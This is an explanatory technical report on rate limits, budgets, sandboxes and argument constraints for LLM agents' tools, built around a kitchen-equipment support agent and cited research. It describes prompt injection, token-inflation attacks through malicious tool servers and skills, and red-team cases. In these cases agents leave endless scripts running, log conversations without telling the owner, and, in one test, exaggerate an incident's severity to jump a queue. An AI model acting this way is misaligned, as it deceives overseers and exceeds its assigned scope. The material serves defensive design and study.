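# Rate Limits and Argument Constraints on the Tools of LLM Agents

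## How an agent calls tools, and where a limit can be enforced

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can draft an email but not send it. In an LLM agent, software runs the model in a loop in which the model chooses an action, reads the result and continues until the task is complete. The actions are tool calls, which are requests to run a named piece of software, such as a file reader or a mail client, with particular arguments. Because ordinary software carries out these calls, it can also refuse them. It may refuse a call because the agent has made too many in a period of time (a rate limit), because a running total of money or text has reached its limit (a budget), because the person who asked is not authorized, or because an argument names a forbidden file, address or quantity (an argument constraint).

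Web services and databases have applied limits of this kind for decades. A conventional client program makes the calls its programmer wrote, but an agent chooses its calls after reading text, some of which comes from strangers.

### One call, from request to result

Take a small firm that sells kitchen equipment and runs an agent to answer customers' messages. The agent has four tools:

- `read_file(path)` returns the contents of a file on the firm's server.
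- `http_get(url)` fetches a web page.
- `send_email(to, body)` sends a message.
- `delete_records(filter)` removes every record in the customer database that matches the filter.

The proprietor set the agent up and is its owner, the person with authority over it. The customers who write to it are non-owners.

Suppose a customer asks for a copy of a lost invoice. The host, which is the software that runs the loop, sends the model the owner's standing instructions, the customer's message and a definition of each tool. A definition consists of a name, a description and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. The model does not receive the code behind the tool. It replies with a structured block along these lines:

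`{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "invoices/1182.txt"}}`

No file has been opened yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The host extracts the tool name and arguments, checks them against any rules it has, and either reads the file or refuses. It adds the outcome to the conversation as a tool result and sends the conversation back to the model. With the invoice now in its input, the model outputs a call to `send_email`. The host checks and runs that call too, and the loop continues until the model replies without a tool call.

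When a tool call is refused, the model receives the refusal by the same path as a result. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists separate error codes for exceeding the web search tool's rate limit and its maximum number of uses. The refusal stops that call but not the task. The model receives the error as more text and may well respond with another call. The same page describes Claude, Anthropic's model, trying two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

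Some tools run outside the host. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the host requests a list of tools from a separate server and then sends that server the calls to run. Other tools run on the model provider's machines. Anthropic runs its web search this way, and a single request from the host may set off several searches before any reply returns. The host does not handle these searches individually, so a counter in the host would not count them. Anthropic's internal loop has its own iteration limit, and when it reaches that limit it pauses and returns control to the host.

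### Causes and kinds of harm

The simplest cause of a harmful call is a mistake by the model, with no attacker involved. For example, the owner asks the agent to remove one duplicate customer, and the model writes a filter that matches everyone who registered in the same month.

Prompt injection is text in a message, page, file or tool result that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because the model reads everything in one context. The user's request and the attacker's text reach the model as the same kind of tokens, the units in which it reads and writes text, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" and treats prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove.

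Attackers have also moved beyond crude commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email from 2025 that resembled a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. The attack succeeded in half of the tests against ChatGPT. Filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss such messages, because detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie. OpenAI therefore aims to limit what a successful manipulation can achieve. It compares the agent to a human support worker. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so a separate system caps the refunds any one customer can receive.

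Newer models resist injection far better than that. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through chat, but on an average of 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that an agent processed. Anyone may write to a support agent as many times as they like. If attempts were independent and each had a 3.77% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in twenty attempts would be about 54%. Real attempts are not independent, and the average combines attacks that never work with some that often do.

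A harmful call can also begin when someone openly asks for something they have no authority to request. For example, a customer might ask for another customer's invoice, or claim to be the owner and ask for a deletion. The model can judge the sender's authority only from the text of the message unless the host supplies a verified identity.

Permission systems differ in the threats they are designed to handle. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 systems that let users restrict an agent. Ten treated the agent as well-meaning but vulnerable to prompt injection or prone to inventing facts. Six treated third-party tools as possible adversaries, and six stated no threat model.

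The damage itself falls under three heads.

**Resource exhaustion** is the use of money, computing power, storage or a service's capacity until something fails or the bill itself causes harm. An attack meant to run up the bill is called denial of wallet. In the support agent, this could be an endless loop of `http_get` calls, each followed by another paid request to the model.

**Exfiltration** is the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. The obvious way to do this is to call `send_email` with the customer list in the body, but `http_get` can also work, because the web address it sends to the server can contain data.

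**Destructive action** means a call that deletes, overwrites or disables something and is hard or impossible to undo. Here that is chiefly `delete_records`.

Exhausting a resource normally takes many calls, or a few very large ones. A cap on the number of calls gives much weaker protection against data leaks and deletions, because one email can leak a whole database and one deletion can empty it.

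### Four places for the same rule

Suppose the owner wants the agent to email only the customer whose enquiry it is handling. That rule can go in the prompt, in the host or a gateway, in the operating system, or in the service that receives the call.

The owner can write the rule in the prompt, as a sentence among the standing instructions. This takes almost no effort, and the owner can include wishes that nobody could turn into code, such as "be careful with complaints". But the rule holds only if the model complies, and any text that misleads the model is in the same context as the rule.

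A few lines of code in the host compare the `to` argument with the address on the open enquiry and refuse the call if they differ. The same code can sit in a gateway, a component between the host and the tools that every call must pass through. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, states that the program enforces permission rules, while instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries but do not change what the program allows. Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, *Secure agent tool usage*, places an agent whose own reasoning decides what it may do at the lowest of five maturity levels. At the fourth level, a gateway evaluates every call outside the model's reasoning and refuses calls by default.

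A check in the host can be fixed code, or it can hand the decision to a second language model or a person. Twelve of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed used deterministic enforcement, a category in which they include asking the user. The five commercial agents they tried tended to use either frequent permission prompts or automatic review by a model, with little for the user to see or adjust. Review by a model takes less human effort than review by a person and is more flexible than code, but the reviewing model, like the agent's own, can be manipulated.

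A rule enforced by the operating system has to be coarser. The system can stop the agent's process from connecting to any machine except the mail server, but it cannot distinguish between recipients, because it handles bytes and network addresses rather than enquiries. However, its limits apply to any code the process runs. Another set of UT Austin slides describes this as a boundary that holds even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

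*AgentBouncer* (2026) restores some of the lost context at the operating-system layer. It intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes for files or network access, and compares them with a prepared profile. Requests outside the profile go to a language model, which judges from the task and the tool call whether the access is necessary and safe. The system stores each verdict for the rest of the run. The drawback is that these decisions depend on a model again.

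The last place to enforce a limit is the service that receives the call. A database can deny the agent's account the right to delete, and a mail provider can cap messages per hour. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate inputs, control access and rate-limit calls. It only recommends that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, set timeouts and keep logs. A limit at the service applies to every program that connects, including ones the owner has forgotten about. But if the agent uses a single credential (a secret that grants access) for all its work, the database cannot distinguish a deletion requested by the owner from one requested by a customer. AWS therefore recommends passing both the agent's identity and the original user's identity along the chain of calls.

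### What a prompt achieves, measured against a proxy

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measures how much weaker a rule is in the prompt than in software. Uppala assembled a registry of 507 tools in MCP format, covering services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and tagged each tool with a domain such as payments, analytics or messaging. An agent had permission to use only one domain. Uppala then wrote 200 tasks for which the best tool was outside that domain.

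The tasks came in four groups of fifty. The forbidden operation was explicit in the first group and implied in the second. The third group included claims of high rank or special approval, and the fourth began with a harmless step that led to a forbidden one. The model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from, depending on the domains.

Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it received the tools of both domains and no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools plus an instruction that listed every authorised tool by name and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy (called a gateway above) removed the unauthorised tools before the model received the list. The metric was the share of tasks in which the model selected an unauthorised tool.

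| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The averages leave out some odd results for particular models and types of request. Claims of rank worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 96% of cases without guidance and still in 22% with the allowlist in its prompt. On tasks that only implied the forbidden action, Qwen failed slightly more often with the allowlist (58%) than without it (52%).

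To list its tools, the agent presents a signed credential that states its role, and the proxy returns only the tools whose tags match that role. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the tool again, in case the model names one that was never on its list. Listing requests took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds to process on a single machine. The 0% result follows from this design and would hold for any model, so it doesn't measure the models' behaviour.

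The other two columns should be read with more caution. Uppala forced the models to call some tool on every adversarial task, so they could not decline. In a separate test, he let them abstain and gave them 100 requests that no authorised tool could satisfy. With the prompt alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99% of the requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The requests differed from the adversarial ones, but Haiku's result suggests that forcing a tool call accounts for much of its 11.5%. He also tried only one wording of the prompt, and all three models were small or old by late 2026.

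Newer models may do much better. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) placed pairs of agents in simulated workplaces where each had technical permission to interfere with the other's work but a written assignment that covered only its own. When interference was profitable, models of the previous generation interfered in nine out of ten episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none of 100. This large improvement may be enough for low-stakes rules. But zero failures in 100 episodes is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and a busy support agent handles a hundred messages in a morning.

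Kanchi also found that none of the three models tested on this point interfered when the interfering action was missing from the list of suggested actions, even though the tool for it remained available. Hiding what an agent should not use thus seems to reduce attempts as well as block them. In Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while a rule that denies certain arguments leaves the tool visible and blocks the matching calls. The current Model Context Protocol also lets a server vary its tool list with the caller's authorisation.

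Uppala says the proxy's guarantee does not hold if an attacker obtains the key that signs the agents' credentials or plants malicious descriptions in the tool registry, or if the agent delegates work to another agent with broader permissions. The proxy also authorises whole tools by their tags, so if it allows `send_email`, it allows emails to every recipient. Restricting the recipient requires an argument constraint.

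### Covering every route to an action

A check protects an action only if every way of performing the action passes through it. Security engineers call a component that meets this standard a reference monitor. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the idea to tool calls using the security researcher James Anderson's criteria, which require the monitor to run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify.

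"Every access" includes repeated ones. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) calls for a check on every attempt, not just the first. In an example from the Model Context Protocol, a server that keeps a shopping basket gives out an identifier, which the model passes back in later calls. Where callers have verified identities, the server should treat the identifier only as a name and confirm on each call that the caller has a right to that basket.

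In the support agent, a rule on the recipients of `send_email` doesn't restrict `http_get`, which can send the same data to any web server. With four tools, the owner can still list the routes by hand. The owner could no longer do so if a fifth tool ran shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), because a single command might read files, fetch pages or connect to the database without calling the other four tools.

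Claude Code can restrict file access through permission rules or an operating-system sandbox, but each misses some access that the other covers. The permission rules can stop the built-in file tools, and the file commands that the program recognises, from reading a file, but they do not cover a script that opens the file itself. The sandbox confines shell commands and every process they start, but the built-in file and web tools run outside it, as do MCP servers. The file-reading tool can therefore still open a folder that is blocked only in the sandbox. A guide from the University of Vermont warns that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. The owner can write the rule in both places, or run the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine so that everything shares one boundary.

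*Kairos* (2026) places its monitor at the single boundary of an isolated environment, where it handles all input and output, whereas a monitor at the tool layer receives only the actions that the agent declares. At the boundary, it is often unclear where a piece of data came from or what the user intended, so a monitor that must release or refuse at once will either block legitimate work or let attacks through. *Kairos* therefore holds some effects in a staging area until the monitor can decide. This cannot work for a request whose answer the agent needs before it continues, such as fetching a page.

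Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that most defences assume tools do what they declare. Their counterexample is a third-party image generator with hidden code that reads the user's login key and sends it to a remote server. The name and arguments of that call would pass any inspection, so a check on calls can't stop the theft. The protection has to come from limits on what the tool's own process may read and contact. The paper also cites an audit of 42,447 community add-ons for agents, in which 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability.

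### Controls and the harms they address

The table pairs each control with the harm it should limit, and its figures for the support agent are invented. Provenance, in the eighth row, is the record of where a value came from.

| Control | Example in the support agent | Harm it should limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | At most 20 `send_email` calls an hour | Resource exhaustion; it also slows leaks and deletions that need many calls |
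| Budget | The task stops after $2 of model use or 40 steps | Resource exhaustion, including denial of wallet |
| Owner-only tool | The host offers `delete_records` only when the owner is asking | Destructive action at a non-owner's request |
| Path rule | `read_file` opens only the current customer's folder | Exfiltration |
| URL allowlist | `http_get` reaches only the courier's and suppliers' sites | Exfiltration |
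| Recipient rule | `send_email` accepts only the address on the open enquiry | Exfiltration |
| Quantity rule | `delete_records` refuses a filter that matches more than one record | Destructive action |
| Provenance rule | The host blocks an email whose body draws on another customer's file | Exfiltration |
| Human confirmation | The owner approves each deletion | Destructive action |
| Operating-system sandbox | The agent's process can write to one folder and contact two machines | Exfiltration and destructive action by undeclared routes |

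Owners tend to treat the rate limits in the top row only as a way to control cost. AWS lists this as a common mistake, because a runaway loop or a prompt injection that triggers mass calls can then damage other systems before anyone responds.

The other rows share a limitation that *AC4A* (2026), a proposal for access control in agents, acknowledges in its own design. The system can keep actions within the permissions it has received, but it cannot ensure that they are the correct actions. For example, a filter that matches exactly one record satisfies the quantity rule even if it is the wrong record. Similarly, in Kanchi's tests, a deterministic monitor blocked every attempt to interfere with a colleague's incident and cut the colleague's avoidable missed deadlines from as many as 15 in 40 episodes to at most 1. But an agent could still push its colleague back in the queue by exaggerating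 the severity of its own incident, which it had permission to edit.

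## How rate limits on tools work

Before each tool call runs, a rate limiter compares a stored count with the limit. It then either allows the call and updates the count, or rejects the call. A rule such as "at most 20 `send_email` calls an hour" must also specify when the hour begins, whose calls count towards the 20, and what happens to calls over the limit.

### Windows and buckets

The simplest limiter divides time into fixed windows. It sets a counter to zero at the start of each window, adds one for each call it admits, and refuses calls once the counter reaches the limit. A limit of N calls per window can let through 2N calls in quick succession around the boundary between two windows. Cloudflare, which runs a gateway for AI traffic, gives the example of a limit of ten requests per ten minutes. Ten requests at 12:09 and ten more at 12:11 all succeed, because they fall into different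 windows. Over a longer time t, with windows of length W, the maximum is N(⌈t/W⌉ + 1) calls, where the brackets mean rounding up.

A sliding window always covers the most recent period of a fixed length. ai-tool-guard's *Rate Limiting*, the manual of a library that wraps an agent's tools, describes the exact version. The library stores the time of every call it admits. When a new call arrives, the library discards the times that are at least one window old, counts the rest, and refuses the call if the count has reached the limit. With a one-minute window, a call made at 59 seconds counts until 119 seconds. An agent can still make all its permitted calls in one burst, but it can't exceed the limit within any period of that length.

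Storing the time of every request takes a lot of memory on a large network. In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats describes an approximation that Cloudflare adopted, which needs only the request counts for the current and previous periods. For example, under a limit of 50 requests a minute, a client might send 42 requests in one minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of the next. Three quarters of the earlier minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. In an analysis of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the method wrongly admitted or refused 0.003% of requests.

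That estimate assumes calls were spread evenly over the previous period, but agents tend to work in bursts. If an agent sent 20 emails at 10:59 under a limit of 20 an hour, the estimate at 11:30 would be 10. The agent could then send 10 more, even though it had already sent 20 in the last hour. A limiter for one agent has only dozens or hundreds of timestamps to store, so it can usually use the exact method.

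The token bucket is a third design. Its "tokens" are permits to make a call, not the units of text that a model reads and writes. The bucket holds at most b permits and gains r permits per unit of time, and any that arrive when it is full are lost. Each call takes one permit, and a call made when the bucket holds less than one is over the limit. The internet standard *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements* (Shenker and Wroclawski, 1997) defines the same two parameters for network traffic, measured in bytes.

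The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives the example of a bucket that holds up to 4 permits and gains a third of a permit every millisecond. The bucket starts full, and one packet arrives each millisecond and needs one permit to pass. Just before each arrival the bucket holds 4, 3⅓, 2⅔, 2, 1⅓ and ⅔ permits, so the first five packets pass and the sixth does not.

The capacity b sets the largest burst, and the refill rate r sets the long-run average. A bucket with b = 20 and r = 20 an hour is easy to misread as a limit of 20 calls an hour, but it can admit 40 in the first hour, 20 at once and another every three minutes. To keep every hour to 20 calls, b plus the hourly refill must be no more than 20.

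| Limiter set to "20 an hour" | Most calls in a sudden burst | Most calls in any hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 40, across a boundary | 40 |
| Sliding window with exact times | 20 | 20 |
| Sliding window estimated from two counts | 20 | Almost 40 |
| Token bucket, b = 20, r = 20 an hour | 20 | 40 |
| Token bucket, b = 5, r = 15 an hour | 5 | 20 |

### Concurrency caps, refusals and queues

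A concurrency cap limits how many calls can be in progress at once. AWS's *Rate limit metrics* describes an agent gateway in which each request occupies a slot from acceptance until its response is complete. The gateway rejects new requests when every slot is taken.

A cap on simultaneous calls deals with slow calls, which a rate limit handles badly. At 60 calls a minute, with each call taking five minutes, 300 calls would be running at once. The cap does little to limit fast calls, since a deletion that takes a tenth of a second can run 36,000 times in an hour without any two overlapping. ai-tool-guard therefore sets both limits in its example for a deletion tool, at three calls a minute and one at a time. It also frees the slot when a tool fails, since otherwise a few crashes would use up the cap permanently.

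A limiter can refuse an excess call or hold it in a queue. A refusal returns an error immediately, often with the number of seconds to wait. A model that receives the error directly may repeat the call at once, which adds another paid request. *Rate limits*, TinyCommand's documentation for an MCP server that agents use to build and run business workflows, says the host should wait the stated time before retrying.

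Queueing suits a call that is useful but not urgent, such as a request to a text-recognition service that accepts only 100 a minute. The host holds the excess calls and runs the oldest first as the limit allows. Queued calls in ai-tool-guard wait indefinitely, so its manual tells developers to set a timeout in the calling program. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rejecting new tasks once a queue is full.

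A queue is a poor choice for destructive calls. It delays them without reducing their number, and a deletion the model requested at nine o'clock might run at noon, after the records have changed.

### Whose calls the counter includes

Every counter has a key that determines which calls it adds together. IronClaw, a personal AI assistant, keys its counters by user and tool, so one user's shell commands don't reduce another user's allowance, or the same user's allowance for web requests. Before a limited tool runs, the host checks one counter for the minute and another for the hour. The test code in version 0.24.0 gives 20 calls a minute and 200 an hour as sensible values for tools that write, while tools that only read have no limit at this layer.

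The comments in IronClaw's code describe a sliding window, but the code sets the count to zero whenever a period expires, which makes it a fixed window. With a limit of 20 calls a minute, an agent could make one call at the start of the minute, 19 at the end and 20 just after the reset, which puts 39 calls within a second or two.

Every choice of key has a drawback. If the support agent's owner keeps a single counter for `send_email`, one persistent customer can use up the hour's 20 emails and leave everyone else without a reply. Counting per customer is fairer, but then a hundred customers can trigger 2,000 emails an hour, and so can one person with a hundred addresses. With a counter per session, anyone can get a new allowance by opening a new conversation.

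A rate limit per credential counts all calls made with that credential, whoever asked for them, but a second credential gets its own limit. TinyCommand, for example, allows each API key (a credential for a program) 60 operations an hour. A limit for the whole organisation caps the total, but one faulty agent can then use it up and block all the others.

Owners can combine several keys. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, a gateway can have up to 50 rate limits, each with its own choice of keys, and a request must pass every limit. The owner of the support agent might allow three emails an hour per customer and 20 an hour for the whole firm.

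The key should also be a value that callers can't choose. Programs that connect through MCP can send their own name with each request, but a glossary by the gateway vendor Zuplo warns that this name is unverified and shouldn't be used for security decisions. Kong's *Rate Limiting Advanced Policy* describes a gateway that counts by authenticated identity where one exists and by network address otherwise. All the support agent's customers reach outside services through the same host, so they would share one counter if the gateway counted by address.

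Sub-agents, which a main agent starts to handle parts of a task, can multiply the number of calls a rate limit allows. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* points out that if N senders each have a bucket with capacity b and refill rate r, their combined traffic can reach Nb at once and Nr per unit of time afterwards. Ten sub-agents, each with b = 5 and r = 10 an hour, could make 50 calls immediately and 100 more each hour. Parallel sessions have the same effect when each has its own counter.

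*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends solving this with a shared counter for agents that use the same API key. The limiter then has to check and update the count in one step. If the limit is 20 and two parallel calls both read a count of 19 before either adds one, both pass and the total reaches 21. IronClaw prevents this by holding a lock while it checks and updates the count. For speed, Cloudflare had its servers update the counts in the background, so some excess requests could get through before the block began.

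A restart can reset the count. IronClaw keeps its counters only in memory. According to a comment in the code, this is acceptable for a first version, and later versions may use the database. If another program restarts the assistant after every crash, the agent gets its full allowance back each time. This matters most when the agent's own calls are causing the crashes.

### Limits in the host and in the receiving service

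The full rate-limiting requirement for servers in the current Model Context Protocol specification is "Rate limit tool invocations" (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The March 2025 specification had the same wording. The requirement sets no number, algorithm or counter key, so a server with an extremely high limit would comply. The recommendations for clients include no rate limit. An owner who relies on the protocol alone gets whatever limits each server's operators chose.

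The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions and lets any running copy of a server handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Server operators therefore can't count calls by protocol session. If each copy keeps its own count, five copies may admit five times the intended number of calls.

The same revision makes it easier to count calls to each tool. Requests over HTTP must now carry the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the body. The Agentic AI Foundation advises operators to reject requests whose header doesn't match the body. Without that check, the gateway could count a call to one tool while the server ran another.

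Refusals have no standard format. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) leaves a range of error codes for developers to define, and servers can also report a problem inside an ordinary tool result. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a proposed web standard, would let any web service state how much of a quota remains and for how many seconds, so that a host could slow down before it received a refusal. According to the draft, these headers do not stop a client from sending requests, so the service still has to enforce its own limit.

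Usually only the host can count calls per customer or per task, because the agent's calls reach the receiving service under a single credential. But the host counts a call to a shell tool as one call, even if it runs a script that sends a thousand web requests. The receiving service counts every request, and restarting the host doesn't reset the service's count.

However, the service's operator chooses limits to protect the service, and they may be far too high to protect a customer from a faulty agent. For `DescribeHosts`, a call that only reads information about rented servers, AWS documents a bucket of 100 permits that refills at 20 a second. A program could make 1.7 million such calls in a day without exceeding the limit.

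AWS's *Implement tool authorization* recommends rate limits at both the gateway and the tool's own interface, and a cap on parallel calls. Owners also need to find out what happens when the limiter fails. By default, AWS's agent gateway lets requests through if its rate-limit service is unavailable or it cannot determine the key, and AWS tells customers not to rely on rate limits alone as a security boundary. The owner of `delete_records` would probably prefer to block requests in those cases, even though that would block legitimate deletions too.

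### How much harm a rate limit allows

A token bucket gives a simple upper bound on the damage from repeated calls. At the start of any interval it holds at most b permits. During a time t it gains at most rt more. Each call takes one permit, so the agent can make at most b + rt calls in that time. If the worst that one call can do is h, then

harm ≤ (b + rt) × h.

Suppose the owner gives `delete_records` a bucket with b = 5 and r = 10 an hour, and the agent begins deleting the wrong customers. Someone notices after two hours and shuts it down. By then the agent has made at most 5 + 10 × 2 = 25 calls. If each call can delete only one record, the firm has lost at most 25 records. If the filter can match every customer, h is the whole table, and the first call may empty it before the rate limit blocks anything.

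If each call deletes one record, detection after one hour instead of two would reduce the maximum loss from 25 records to 15. Halving the refill rate would have the same effect. Even immediate detection might not save the first five records, because the agent can use the full bucket within seconds. Four sub-agents with separate buckets could delete 100 records in the two hours. If a limiter keeps its bucket in memory, each restart could add up to five more deletions.

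The maximum number of calls a rate limit allows over a given period depends on its algorithm. A fixed window of ten calls an hour could allow 30 deletions in two hours if that period overlapped three windows. An exact sliding window with the same limit would allow at most 20 before the two hours were up.

Some services count the resources a call affects. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* lists a separate resource bucket, with a capacity of 1,000 permits, for `TerminateInstances`, which permanently shuts down rented virtual machines. Shutting down 50 machines in one call uses 50 permits, so combining deletions into one call doesn't avoid the limit. But a firm with 40 machines could lose them all before the limit had any effect, so it would need its own, much smaller cap on how many machines one call can shut down.

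Refusals can also shorten the time to detection. In the example, a runaway loop would use its five permits almost at once and then be refused. If that refusal alerted the owner, t might fall from two hours to a few minutes, and the loss from 25 records to five or six. Such an alarm needs a limit close to normal use. The owner can't set the limit below what the busiest legitimate hour requires without blocking real work, and an attacker or a faulty agent can use that same capacity.

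A rate limit may never block a slow sequence of harmful calls. An agent that deletes ten records an hour would stay within the limit indefinitely and could delete 1,680 records in a week, or 1,685 if it also used the initial burst. This maximum keeps growing until someone notices. To cap the total in advance, the owner needs a budget, which applies however slowly the calls arrive.

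## How agents are made to exhaust money, computing power and storage

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) presents eleven case studies from two weeks in early 2026 when twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, long-term memory, scheduled tasks and messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, and both owners and non-owners could reach it by email or on the chat platform Discord. The agents had unrestricted access to a shell, faced no restrictions on their use of tools, and could edit their own standing instructions.

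### Loops and a full mail server

A non-owner made four attempts to draw the agents into endless loops. In the mildest, the non-owner asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped. The non-owner then asked for a check that would alter the file Ash was watching. Ash set up two background scripts to do this, with no stopping condition, and reported that the setup was complete. When the non-owner asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources among the problems, but it left both scripts running.

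Next, the non-owner had Ash start a conversation with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code for comparison, but it ended the exchange after about six minutes. Finally, the non-owner told each agent to reply to the other's posts and add a question. That conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In that time, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

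Sixty thousand tokens is not much, since Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured about that many input tokens in *Clawdrain* for one ordinary OpenClaw request to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 19 cents. The background processes are more worrying than the conversation because a script can run without calling the model. It may then add nothing to the token count, and the host counts it as a single tool call.

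The storage case was even simpler. A non-owner asked two other agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her. Without notifying the owner, each started a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, and the mail server failed after about ten of them. The attachments totaled roughly 100 MB, or 0.5% of an agent's disk, so the server failed long before the disk would have filled. A rate limit on the agents' tools would not have counted the attachments, because receiving an email isn't a tool call.

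These cases show what can happen without limits. They are not evidence that limits fail, since the researchers ran no comparison with limits in place. They also do not show how often agents loop. Two of the four attempts ended without intervention, and Shapira and colleagues aimed to establish that such failures exist, not to estimate their frequency.

Common software for building agents already caps loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) notes that LangChain has a maximum number of iterations and warns that disabling it may cause infinite loops, and that OpenAI's agent toolkit raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. A loop can still become endless when no effective cap covers the path that returns results to the model. A cap on the steps in one task might not have ended the nine-day conversation, because each incoming message could have started a new task with a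 new count.

### Why long chains of calls cost so much

The host normally resends the whole conversation to the model after each tool result, so the model processes the earlier text again on every call. Some providers store the conversation themselves, but they can still charge for the earlier text as input.

Suppose the first prompt has P tokens and every tool result adds T tokens. The first call to the model reads P tokens, the second reads P + T, the third reads P + 2T, and the Nth reads P + (N − 1)T. Added together, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, show, this gives

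total input = NP + N(N − 1)T/2.

With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, ten calls use 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 input tokens. Fifty calls use 100,000 + 1,225,000 = 1,325,000, about twenty times as many. At $3 per million input tokens, the bill rises from 20 cents to about $4. The formula leaves out the model's output, which is also added to the history and usually costs more per token.

Fifty calls count the same toward a rate limit whether an agent makes them in one task or in five tasks of ten calls each. But the agent reads 325,000 tokens in total across the five short tasks, about a quarter of what it reads in the long one.

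A large tool result adds the most tokens when it arrives early, because the model reads it again in every later call. If the first call in a fifty-call task returns 10,000 extra tokens, rereading them in the 49 remaining calls adds 490,000 tokens to the total. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways attackers inflate token use: persistent context, large tool outputs, and loops triggered by errors. Large outputs raise T and loops raise N, and the two multiply because the context persists.

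Zhang and colleagues checked this effect in a small test with GPT-5.5, which had to find a fact in a three-page document. When they added about 400 tokens of padding to the first page only, the next three model calls carried 404, 407 and 404 extra tokens, although the later pages were normal. When they padded every page, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, but the researchers discarded the token counts from two because of unexplained jumps.

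Providers often charge less for input they have recently processed and cached, but the amount of text still grows. In the longest Gemini runs that Dong and colleagues measured, about 198,000 of 219,000 input tokens came from the cache.

### Attacks through tools, skills and prompts

Attackers can lengthen these chains on purpose, and what they can inflate depends on which part of the system they control.

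*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who runs a tool server. The attacker changes only text fields, so that the server withholds its correct result until the agent has made a series of long, useless calls. A limit on the length of one model reply doesn't stop this, because each call gets a new allowance. In tests of six models on 464 queries from two collections, Mistral Large had the largest increase. Its average output rose from 87 tokens per query to 57,255, which is 658 times as many. At $15 per million output tokens, the output cost of a query would rise from about a tenth of a cent to 86 cents.

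The agent usually still completed the task. An attack counted as a success only if the final answer was right, and attacks succeeded on 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and collection. Without the attack, the agents solved 84% to 100% of queries. An owner who checked only the answers would rarely notice anything wrong.

When the victim runs the model on its own hardware, the attack reduces the capacity left for other work. In one of the worst cases, energy use rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. The share of GPU memory holding ongoing conversations rose from typically below 1% to between 35% and 74%, and a harmless job on the same machine ran at about half its normal speed. These measurements come from a simulator with prepared tool results and only one tool per task.

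Dong and colleagues tried a similar attack on a real OpenClaw installation and got very different results. Their attacker publishes a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. The malicious skill makes the agent go through a long verification procedure before it returns harmless data. But OpenClaw agents have a shell, and the models often wrote short scripts to produce the long text the procedure required. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total output never exceeded 1,273 tokens in the reported results. Most of the growth in token use came from the model rereading the conversation after every step.

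| Model | Input tokens, ordinary request | Input tokens under attack | Cost, ordinary request | Highest cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | $0.02 | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | $0.19 | $1.01 |

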